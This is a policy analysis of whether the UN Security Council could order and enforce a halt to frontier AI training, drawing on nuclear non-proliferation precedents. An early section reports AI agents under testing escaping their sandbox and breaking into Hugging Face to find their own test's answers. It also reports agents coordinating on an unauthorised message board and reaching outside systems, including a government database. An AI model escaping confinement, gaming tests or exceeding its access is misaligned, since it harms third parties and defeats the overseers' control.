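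A Council meeting is weak evidence that the permanent members would accept anything more. The country holding the monthly presidency can usually arrange one. If a member objects to the agenda, the Council decides by a procedural vote, which needs nine votes in favor and which no member can veto.

Agreed texts are better evidence, but there are very few. By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one on technology itself, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments. All fifteen members have to accept a presidential statement, and it does not normally bind states. In this one, drafted by Switzerland, the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. Security Council Report found that earlier drafts also encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports to the Council and referred to outside expert advice. Negotiators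 removed both, along with a reference to *anticipating* the effects of science. A training halt would require the Council to act before most of the harm had happened, so the removal of that last reference is discouraging.

The most recent meeting, on 24 November 2026, was an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Council AI had set off an uncontrolled race. He wanted states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of checking risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Press accounts of this debate and of the meeting two months earlier mention no resolution or presidential statement from either.

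### The incidents behind the September 2026 meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called ministers together on the 23rd, during the General Assembly's annual week of speeches. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possibility that humans lose control of them. AI came up in 128 of the 194 General Assembly speeches that year, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

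Several incidents had made that possibility less abstract. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the agents were looking for the answers to their own test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

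OpenAI also confirmed that its agents played a part in an earlier incident in May, involving the software library RubyGems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

These incidents help the case for Council action because they crossed borders and, in Australia, reached a government's own systems. But they were break-ins with no reported deaths, and governments have been slow to call even deliberate cyberattacks by other states threats to the peace. Governments often write to the Council about such attacks, but Security Council Report found that few of the letters invoke Article 39. They usually describe the attack only as serious and a violation of sovereignty.

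### What the witnesses asked for

Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that the dangers were "real and imminent", as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

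Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI, and rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. Stanciuc quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Of all the requests, licensing comes closest to a halt, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop a training run, and there would be a halt if every regulator refused every application above some level. But each government could run its own licensing system without an order from the Council.

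Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That principle could justify stopping a good deal of training, but he addressed it to companies. He asked governments for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses.

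Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against keeping powerful AI in a few companies and countries, and argued for more open-source tools.

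Much of this would be useful to a halt, which needs agreed tests and ways to check compliance. But a government could accept all of these requests, except perhaps licensing, and never have to stop a training run.

### Where the five governments stand

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) summarises the positions of all five permanent members for China's state news agency. France and Britain were the most worried. France's Barrot said that AI capabilities had to develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this would mean slowing training whenever safety work fell behind, but Barrot drew a milder conclusion, urging states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

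France also had to explain why the Council should deal with AI. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This is the legally stronger part of its case, because the Council has treated the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a threat to the peace since 2004. In the article published a month later, Barrot relied more on the summer's incidents. He wrote that they showed models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that models were a very real threat when they did. That wording is close to Article 39, but Barrot used it in a magazine, not in a draft resolution, and described the meeting as the first stage of an effort that would take time.

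Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council he agreed with the heads of the AI companies that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. He wanted safe models, transparent companies and better protection against accidents, and argued that countries would only get the full benefits of AI once regulation was in place. Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The G20 includes all five permanent members, works by consensus and cannot issue legally binding orders. Britain would probably have started with the Council if it thought the Council was ready to regulate AI.

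The United States rejected both a halt and international regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new global structures. He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He had taken the same position at the September 2025 meeting, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

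American opposition to a halt is a separate objection from American distrust of the UN. If an American government came to fear its own companies' models but still distrusted the UN, it would stop the companies under American law and perhaps make a deal with China. It would need the Council only if it also wanted to bind other countries.

China's position is less clear. At the November debate its ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). This is the clearest support for a UN role from either AI superpower. But the UN also includes the General Assembly and many specialised bodies, and China hasn't always wanted the Council to be the body that acts. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called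 the subject "highly specialized and technical" and suggested other forums would suit it better.

Fu also defended several things that a halt would restrict. In September Fu said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and urged them to promote open-source models, as China does. In November Fu objected to technological barriers and to defining national security too broadly. A halt would need barriers of some kind, because governments would have to track the chips and keep them from states that refused to stop. It would also leave American companies with the lead they had when it began. China might still accept that if it feared the next generation of American models more than it minded being second, but Fu's reported remarks don't suggest this.

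Russia wants each state to decide its own AI controls. Its deputy ambassador told the September meeting that human control over AI was the first requirement for reducing the risks, and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. A year earlier, Russia had questioned whether AI as a broad theme fell within the Council's mandate. It has also worried that Council discussions would pre-empt the General Assembly's work on cybersecurity and the expert talks on autonomous weapons. A binding order on training would conflict with nearly every part of that position.

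Support for UN governance of AI is therefore fairly common among the permanent members, but none of them supports a halt. France, Britain and China all spoke in favour of international rules. Only the United States was reported to have addressed a pause directly, and it rejected the idea. The United States would very probably veto a draft resolution ordering a halt in late 2026, and Russia might well veto it too.

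Even a government that favours rules for companies may not want them for its own armed forces. NYU CIC expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation of it. A halt that covers state laboratories, as the draft resolution above does, would meet the same resistance.

### A veto over the order and over the penalty

A permanent member could still use its veto to block enforcement after an order has passed. Suppose the United States voted for a halt, and two years later a new administration let an American company start a forbidden training run. The United States would be in breach of the Charter. But the Council would need another resolution to condemn it, send investigators or impose sanctions, and the United States could veto any such resolution. It could also block a presidential statement of concern, because those need consensus.

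The drafters could try to solve this by writing the penalties into the original resolution. For example, a ban on selling AI chips might apply automatically to any state that a named body found in breach. This would legally resemble snapback but would be much harder politically, since a permanent member would have to approve sanctions against itself in advance.

The clearest example of a permanent member blocking enforcement against itself is the United States in its dispute with Nicaragua. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contra rebels and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, and that it had to stop and pay compensation. The United States, which had disputed the Court's jurisdiction and withdrawn from the proceedings, did not comply.

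Article 94 of the Charter lets a state that has won a case go to the Council if the loser doesn't carry out the judgment. Nicaragua did this in October 1986. Its draft resolution called for full and immediate compliance but contained no sanctions. On 28 October eleven members voted for it, Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Six days later the General Assembly made the same call by 94 votes to 3, but American aid to the Contras continued. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case without having received the compensation.

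The United States had no veto over the judgment itself, so Nicaragua got an authoritative ruling that the law was on its side, but it couldn't get the Council to press the United States to comply. An attempt to enforce a training halt through the courts would face the same problem. A court could rule that an American or Chinese training run was illegal, but other governments would have to respond with their own measures, such as export controls, or resume training themselves.

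A permanent member can also use its veto to protect other countries. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the United States could veto sanctions against the host country. Such vetoes are common. Russia repeatedly vetoed resolutions on Syria during its civil war, and the United States has done the same for Israel. The Council could therefore enforce a halt most reliably against states with no ally among the five permanent members, but those states own few of the world's AI chips.

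### Ways round the veto

Only abstention leads to a binding order. In March 2011 Russia and China abstained and let the Council authorise force in Libya. Both later complained that NATO had gone far beyond what the Council approved, and the experience probably made them more cautious about abstaining again.

Russia might still abstain on AI if Washington and Beijing both supported a halt, since a lone veto would annoy both of them and Russia has fewer frontier developers to protect. A state with leading AI companies seems to have less reason to abstain. Its government could tell those companies that it hadn't voted to close them down, but the order would still bind it. That may appeal to a government that privately wants a halt and fears the domestic reaction, but not to one that opposes a halt.

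Article 27(3), which requires a party to a dispute to abstain, can't stop a veto under Chapter VII, but it might help the Council adopt weaker measures under Chapter VI. For example, Australia could bring a dispute with the United States over the agent that got into its health database. If the Council dealt with this under Chapter VI, the United States would have to abstain, and nine other members could recommend that it suspend the model's training. They could probably also set up an investigation under Article 34, which is also in Chapter VI.

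Even this is optimistic, because the Council rarely applies the rule. Lawyers often cite June 1960 as the last clear example, when Argentina did not take part in the vote on its complaint that Israel had abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood. A permanent member can also argue that the Council is considering a general "situation" and not a "dispute", and the Charter doesn't specify who decides which it is.

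**Uniting for Peace** is a procedure for taking the question to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it in November 1950, after the Soviet Union had blocked the Council over Korea. If a veto keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can request an emergency session, to be called within 24 hours. The Council's decision to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

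The Assembly could use this to recommend that all states stop training above a set limit and stop selling AI chips to any state that refused. In May 1951, during the Korean War, it similarly recommended that every state embargo arms, petroleum, atomic energy materials and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. Such a recommendation needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, which would give it considerable political weight, and governments that already wanted to restrict exports could act on it together.

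No state would have to obey a General Assembly recommendation to halt training. If a government followed one by cutting off chip sales and an importer sued it under a trade agreement, it couldn't rely on Article 103 of the UN Charter, because that article gives priority to obligations under the Charter and a recommendation creates none. The government would have to look for an exception in the trade agreement itself.

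The procedure has worked best when the most powerful state was on the Assembly's side. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on the Suez crisis, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire. The two countries gave way within days, largely because of financial pressure from the United States. After Russia's veto in February 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Russia did not, and Ukraine was still at war in September 2026. If the United States ignored a recommendation to halt training, only China could put comparable pressure on it, and China would also have to consider the interests of its own companies.

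In the **Certain Expenses opinion** of 1962, the International Court of Justice found that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", not exclusive. The Assembly may therefore also organise missions with the consent of the states concerned, but only the Council can order coercive measures. The case arose because some states, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for UN operations such as the peacekeeping force the Assembly had sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis. The Court advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs were expenses of the UN that all members had to share.

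For AI, this means the Assembly could create an inspection agency without the Council, send it to any country that agreed to admit it, and charge the cost to every member, including states that had voted against it. This would be valuable, since a halt needs inspectors whichever body orders it. But the force in Egypt left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its consent, and inspectors in a data centre would also have to leave if their host did the same. The duty to pay has also been hard to enforce against powerful states. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay after the opinion, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to take away the Soviet vote in the Assembly over the arrears.

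**The 2022 veto rule**, which Liechtenstein proposed, requires the General Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The Assembly invites the state that cast the veto to speak first, but the state doesn't have to attend, and the debate doesn't overturn the veto. The rule has hardly deterred the permanent members, which cast eight vetoes in 2024. If one of them vetoed an AI training halt, it would at least have to either defend its veto in public, with the test results available to everyone, or stay silent.

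Council members can also do some preparatory work without the agreement of all five permanent members. Security Council Report suggests an informal expert group on technology, which one or more members could set up without a resolution or presidential statement. Members created similar groups on protecting civilians in 2009 and on climate in 2020. Such a group couldn't make decisions, but it could bring in people who test frontier models and work out which results should worry the Council. The Council could then use that work if a crisis changed a government's mind.

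### What a change would look like

The American position can change with an election. In June 2024 the United States joined more than sixty other states, including Britain and France, in a statement calling for a more comprehensive Council approach to cyber threats. Six months later it convened the Council's second meeting on AI. By September 2025 a new administration was telling the Council that it rejected international control of AI. A future government could reverse this position again, though neither party's officials have told the Council that they want a halt.

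One sign that the permanent members might allow a binding halt would be a joint text that called frontier AI a *threat to international peace and security*, because they have so far preferred to speak of opportunities and risks. Another would be a letter to the Council that invoked Article 39 after an AI incident, especially if it came from a country that the United States or China would be reluctant to offend. More friendly statements about cooperation would be only weak evidence.

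A vote in the General Assembly would be a low-stakes test of whether the permanent members would allow a binding halt. The Assembly could pass a non-binding recommendation that governments acquire the legal power to stop a training run and be ready to use it together. A permanent member that voted against this would be very unlikely to let a binding version through the Council. An American abstention would be a large change from Kratsios's position. A Chinese vote in favour would show that China's support for UN governance extends to limits on its own developers.

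The equivalent in the Council would be a short draft resolution that declared one defined AI capability, such as helping novices build biological weapons, a threat to international peace and required states to prepare for a halt without ordering one. France and Britain are the most likely sponsors. If the United States and China both let it pass, negotiating the halt itself would become realistic. If either vetoed it, the sponsors would know which government they still had to persuade, and the General Assembly would debate the veto within ten working days.

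## What happened when the Council ordered weapons programmes to stop

Even if the permanent members allowed an order to pass, it would work only if the states it bound obeyed it. The Council has often told individual governments to stop work on weapons, and most of them carried on. Iraq largely complied, but only after losing a war. North Korea and Iran defied binding orders for years, and India and Pakistan ignored a weaker demand.

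### Iraq: disarmed after a defeat

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. On 3 April the Council adopted Resolution 687 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the sites used to research and produce them. It also had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons. The formal ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting these terms, which it did within days. In August the Council adopted Resolution 707, which required Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

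The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, handled the rest. Their inspectors had and needed far wider access than usual. Before the war the IAEA had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without discovering its secret enrichment programme. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September Iraqi guards held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors wouldn't hand back documents about the weapons programme.

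By the time inspectors left in December 1998, the Special Commission had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The biological programme took longer to find. Iraq didn't admit to it until 1995, and the main production plant, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed factory, stood until 1996.

The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, saying that Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The team found some old munitions but no stockpiles. Iraq had therefore done most of what the Council ordered, although it had lied about much of it.

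There is unusually good evidence of Saddam's motives because the Survey Group had captured documents and could question him and other Iraqi officials. It concluded that he mainly wanted the sanctions lifted and hoped to rebuild some of the weapons afterwards. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States weakened that incentive in March 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said Washington disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions lifted in return for disarmament alone.

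Because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, it couldn't prove that they were gone. A government that stopped an AI project would have the same difficulty, and probably a worse one. It could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors, but it would be very hard to show that nobody had kept a copy.

### North Korea: more sanctions and more tests

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1718, which ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes completely, verifiably and irreversibly. The Council also demanded an end to nuclear tests and ballistic missile launches, and banned trade with the country in major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries.

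North Korea tested nuclear weapons again in 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016 and once in 2017. The Council responded by tightening sanctions. A report from the states that now monitor them, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ten resolutions between 2006 and 2017. North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles over the same period. In April 2026 the IAEA's head put the arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

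Inspectors could verify North Korea's compliance on the ground only briefly. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, let them return in 2007, and expelled them again in 2009. The 2007 return was part of a deal with five other countries, under which North Korea shut down its main reactor in exchange for fuel oil. Its clearest pause in nuclear production after Resolution 1718 therefore came from that deal, though the sanctions may have helped bring the deal about.

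North Korea's government seems to believe it needs the weapons to survive. In January 2016 its state news agency argued that Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes. A government that believes this has little reason to disarm for the sake of trade. In October 2026 its foreign ministry said sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

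Some states also failed to fully enforce the sanctions. In 2017 the Council required every state to send home all North Koreans earning income on its territory by the end of 2019. In the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), eleven governments estimate that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries. They estimate that these workers earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China and Russia, which had both voted for the ban. Russia had created a student visa scheme to disguise the workers.

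### The end of the North Korea panel

A UN Panel of Experts had tracked such violations since June 2009 and published two reports a year, under a mandate the Council had to renew annually. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it for another year and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Western governments accused Russia of hiding its own purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. *Russia's Veto* (CSIS, 2024) describes the vote as arguably the third step in an effort by Russia to undermine sanctions it had once supported.

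The panel closed on 30 April 2024. The sanctions stayed in force and the Council committee that oversees them continued to exist, but it had lost its investigators. By August 2026 it had no chair either, because Council members couldn't agree on how to divide up committee posts for the year.

In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Russia and China can't veto its work. By September 2026 it had published three reports, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cyber activity and its overseas workers. Before releasing the last one, it contacted 35 governments so they could respond.

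Security Council Report notes that some Council members think the team has less authority than a body appointed by the Council. The team consists only of the United States and its partners, whereas the UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts. If a veto ended UN monitoring of a training halt, a similar coalition could monitor data centres using satellite images, power use and chip sales. But the team's highest estimate of the number of North Korean workers abroad is nearly three times its lowest, and an estimate that imprecise would not be good enough to tell whether a country was training above a fixed limit.

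### Iran: an order that covered research

Iran is the closest precedent for a training halt. The Council told it to stop enriching uranium, an activity with both civilian and military uses, and expressly included research and development. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The same spinning machines, called centrifuges, can make fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Similarly, one cluster of AI chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

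In the United Nations' *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting* (2006), Iran's representative argued that its nuclear programme was peaceful and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised its right to enrich uranium. Iran had voluntarily suspended enrichment during more than two years of negotiations, and said the Council was punishing it for exercising that right again. Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006) argued that the resolution undermined Iran's case because the Council's order would override any right to enrich under the treaty, as in the Lockerbie case.

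Resolution 1696 gave Iran until 31 August 2006 to suspend enrichment and imposed no sanctions. Qatar cast the only vote against, saying that the region was already "inflamed" and that waiting a few more days for Iran's reply to an offer of talks would do no harm. When Iran kept enriching, the Council imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*).

Iran kept adding centrifuges throughout this period. The Institute for Science and International Security (2006) described one cascade, a linked group of 164 centrifuges, running at the pilot plant in August 2006. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* records two such cascades installed at the main plant at Natanz in early 2007 and eighteen by November. An IAEA report excerpted in Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran* gives the figures for 2009.

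| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | What it added | Centrifuges installed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Order to suspend enrichment, including research | 164 in the pilot plant (August 2006) |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Bans on nuclear and missile trade, asset freezes, suspension of heavy-water work | 328 at Natanz's main plant (early 2007) |
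| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports, more asset freezes | 2,952 at the main plant (November 2007) |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel bans, wider trade bans | 8,692 at the main plant (November 2009) |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Embargo on major arms, ban on ballistic missile activity, panel of experts | More than 19,000 at all sites (November 2013) |

Indonesia abstained on Resolution 1803 because it doubted that more sanctions would work. In September 2008 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1835, which only reaffirmed the earlier demands and did not invoke Chapter VII. Brazil and Turkey voted against Resolution 1929, and Lebanon abstained.

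Installed machines were not always running. In November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into 3,936 of the 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz. In November 2013, by the Bipartisan Policy Center's count, about 8,840 were operating there out of more than 16,000 installed. Technical trouble and sabotage each accounted for some of the gap. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009. The count of installed machines overstates how much uranium Iran could enrich, but it is a fair measure of whether the government had stopped expanding its enrichment programme.

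The research ban failed too. By November 2013 Iran had installed 1,008 centrifuges of a more advanced model at Natanz. Inspectors lost regular access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts after it stopped applying a wider inspection agreement in February 2006. But Iran broke the Council's main order openly, in declared enrichment plants that inspectors still visited regularly, so they could confidently and repeatedly report that enrichment continued. The IAEA (2013) called the Council's resolutions mandatory and listed the areas where Iran had not met its obligations.

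### What brought Iran to the 2015 deal

Hassan Rouhani became president of Iran in August 2013 after promising voters he would ease the country's isolation. Over the next three months, Iran installed only four more of its older centrifuges at Natanz, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013). The Council had adopted no new sanctions resolution on Iran for three years, so a new Council order can't explain why installation nearly stopped. The election and the prospect of a deal fit the timing much better.

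Sanctions had made a deal attractive, but the most damaging ones came from the United States and the European Union rather than the Council. From the end of 2011, American law exposed foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank to penalties, and in July 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, its currency collapsed and its economy shrank. The Council had never banned the oil trade, and China and Russia were unlikely to allow it to.

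The Council's resolutions still helped governments put pressure on Iran. In the preamble to Resolution 1929, the Council noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, and the EU cited the resolution when it brought in tougher measures that summer. The resolutions also made the coalition easier to build, because governments reluctant to follow Washington could say they were enforcing a UN decision. But the United States and the EU acted under their own laws, so the Bipartisan Policy Center goes too far in describing the six resolutions as the legal basis of the international sanctions.

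Pressure alone doesn't explain the deal either. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center found that Iran installed about 9,000 centrifuges in less than two years from the summer of 2011, just as the sanctions were becoming most severe. Iran may have installed them to have something to trade. The United States also changed its position. It had demanded no enrichment at all, but by 2013 it was willing to accept a limited programme under inspection.

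Under the deal, Iran kept enriching with 5,060 of its older centrifuges and put the others into storage, according to Iran Watch. It never carried out the suspension the Council had ordered in 2006. In Resolution 2231, the Council dropped that demand and endorsed the limits Iran had negotiated. The order still gave the states negotiating with Iran something to offer, because Iran wanted the resolutions lifted. On this evidence, the deal came mainly from sanctions by large economies and a more modest American demand, and the legal order helped both.

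After the deal broke down, American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 and further strikes from February to April 2026 destroyed most of Iran's nuclear assets, according to Stricker and Dubowitz in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*.

### India and Pakistan: a demand without Chapter VII

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172 (United Nations, *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted*, 1998). The Council demanded that both countries refrain from further tests, and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and making material for them. It only encouraged other states to withhold equipment and technology that could help these programmes.

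The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII. It called the tests "a serious threat to global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation" but did not find that they were a threat to the peace. Under the Namibia test, India and Pakistan could argue that most of the resolution was non-binding advice. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Russia told the meeting that the economic measures some countries had imposed on their own were unjustified.

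India and Pakistan both kept their programmes, and each now has well over a hundred warheads. Neither has tested since 1998, which is consistent with one part of the Council's demand. But India had announced a halt to testing on 21 May, more than two weeks before the vote. By the time Pakistan announced its own halt on 11 June, five days after the vote, India had already committed and American sanctions were in place, so it is hard to give the Council much credit.

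Pakistan said India's tests had left it no choice. Gambia told the meeting that having "one set of rules for some and another for others" could not be justified, a complaint aimed at a Council whose permanent members all had nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear goods lifted their general ban on civilian sales to India, although India had kept its weapons. Governments watching could reasonably conclude that a large, friendly country can ignore the Council and wait for others to accept the result.

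### How far the cases apply to AI

Three binding orders and one weaker demand are too few to calculate a success rate. They also over-represent defiant governments, because the Council usually steps in only after a government has refused milder requests. South Korea and Taiwan gave up secret nuclear weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s under American pressure, and the Council never had to order them to stop. A training halt, by contrast, would apply to many governments that had no wish to defy the Council.

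None of the states that the Council ordered to stop had a veto, yet Iraq, Iran and North Korea held out for years under heavy sanctions. The United States or China could hold out much more easily, since each could veto any Council penalty and has far more economic power. The cases are therefore most useful for predicting how a middle-sized country might resist a halt, and of very little use for predicting what the two countries where most frontier training takes place would do.

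Each order also singled out one or two countries while others carried on with the same work. Iran could point to states that enriched uranium freely. A training halt that covered every state, including the permanent members, would weaken that grievance, since no government would have to stop while its rivals legally continued. But the countries enforcing the halt would also have to give up something valuable themselves. Enforcing the orders against Iran and North Korea did not require the United States, Russia or China to close any of their own laboratories.

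The motives for AI training may also differ from those for weapons programmes. The governments of Iraq and North Korea saw their weapons as protection against enemies. Most AI training is commercial, and a company that can't buy chips, borrow money or sell to foreign customers may comply sooner than a government that fears invasion. This difference would shrink if governments came to see frontier models as decisive in war, because they would then protect their laboratories as Iran protected its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

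Verification looks like the hardest part of applying this approach to AI. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, and commercial satellite photographs confirmed it by December, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones*. Satellites can also photograph large data centres, but the images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors would need records from the machines or a permanent presence on site.

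Inspectors enforcing an AI training halt would also need to work much faster. Iran took months or years to add thousands of centrifuges, so quarterly IAEA reports were frequent enough to track the expansion. A large AI cluster could finish a forbidden training run in little more than a day, so quarterly inspections could miss dozens of runs.

Iran's progress on advanced centrifuges suggests that bans on research are hard to enforce. A developer under a halt could still look for better training methods in small experiments that inspectors would struggle to detect, and those methods would make the next large run cheaper or more powerful. A halt resolution could ban this research too, as Resolution 1696 did for enrichment research, but nobody could reliably check compliance. Inspectors would probably do better to focus on the large clusters.

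Even a successful halt to AI training would be easier to reverse than a halt to a nuclear programme. Under the 2015 deal, Iran put centrifuges into storage, where inspectors could seal and count them, and air strikes later destroyed equipment that takes years to replace. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, but the developer could already have copied the model to another country.

### Separating the order from the pressure

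Almost every Council order has come with sanctions or the threat of them, so it is difficult to tell whether a government that complied was obeying the law or avoiding penalties. Iran, however, was under an order with no UN penalties attached for nearly five months, from Resolution 1696 to Resolution 1737. The order alone had no visible effect, as Iran kept enriching uranium. It began installing centrifuges at its main plant in January 2007, soon after the Council imposed sanctions.

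American and IAEA officials had expected Iran to have five cascades at its pilot plant by August 2006, but it was running only one, intermittently. The slow pace may not have been a response to the Council's order, because the delay had begun before it. Diplomats in Vienna told the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran was either holding back during the diplomacy or having trouble with the machines.

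Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. The Council had never ordered it to do so. Iran suspended enrichment during its earlier talks with European governments, when a Council order was only a threat, but refused to suspend it once the order came. These cases suggest that a halt doesn't require an order, though the possibility of one may strengthen the negotiators' position.

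The effect on other states is probably easier to measure than the effect on the target. Some governments impose sanctions mainly when the Council requires them. New Zealand, for example, had no general sanctions law of its own before 2022. If trade with Iran fell sharply after each resolution in such countries, and much less in countries that already had their own sanctions, the difference would roughly measure what the legal duty added. The dispute over snapback allows a newer comparison, because some governments accept that the old sanctions on Iran bind them again and others don't, while both face American pressure. That comparison would have to adjust for friendliness to Washington, which makes governments more likely to accept that the sanctions have returned.

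Records of why officials acted would be the most direct evidence of whether a Council order changed their decisions. Iraq is the only one of these cases where outsiders could search the government's files and question its leaders, and they found that its ruler had been thinking about sanctions. For AI, the Council could gather evidence before a crisis by ordering states to give a national authority the power to stop training runs, setting a deadline but no penalty for missing it. It could then ask each government that passed such a law when it began drafting, and whether it would have passed the law without the order.

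## How well states carry out orders addressed to all of them

Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, already requires all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. More than twenty-two years later, almost all states have reported to the Council on their laws. The laws themselves are much less complete than the reporting, and there is little information on how well governments enforce them.

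### How the Council keeps track

The Council's 1540 Committee relies mostly on governments to describe their own laws. By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent in a first report, according to the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). Eight had not, down from seventeen in 2016.

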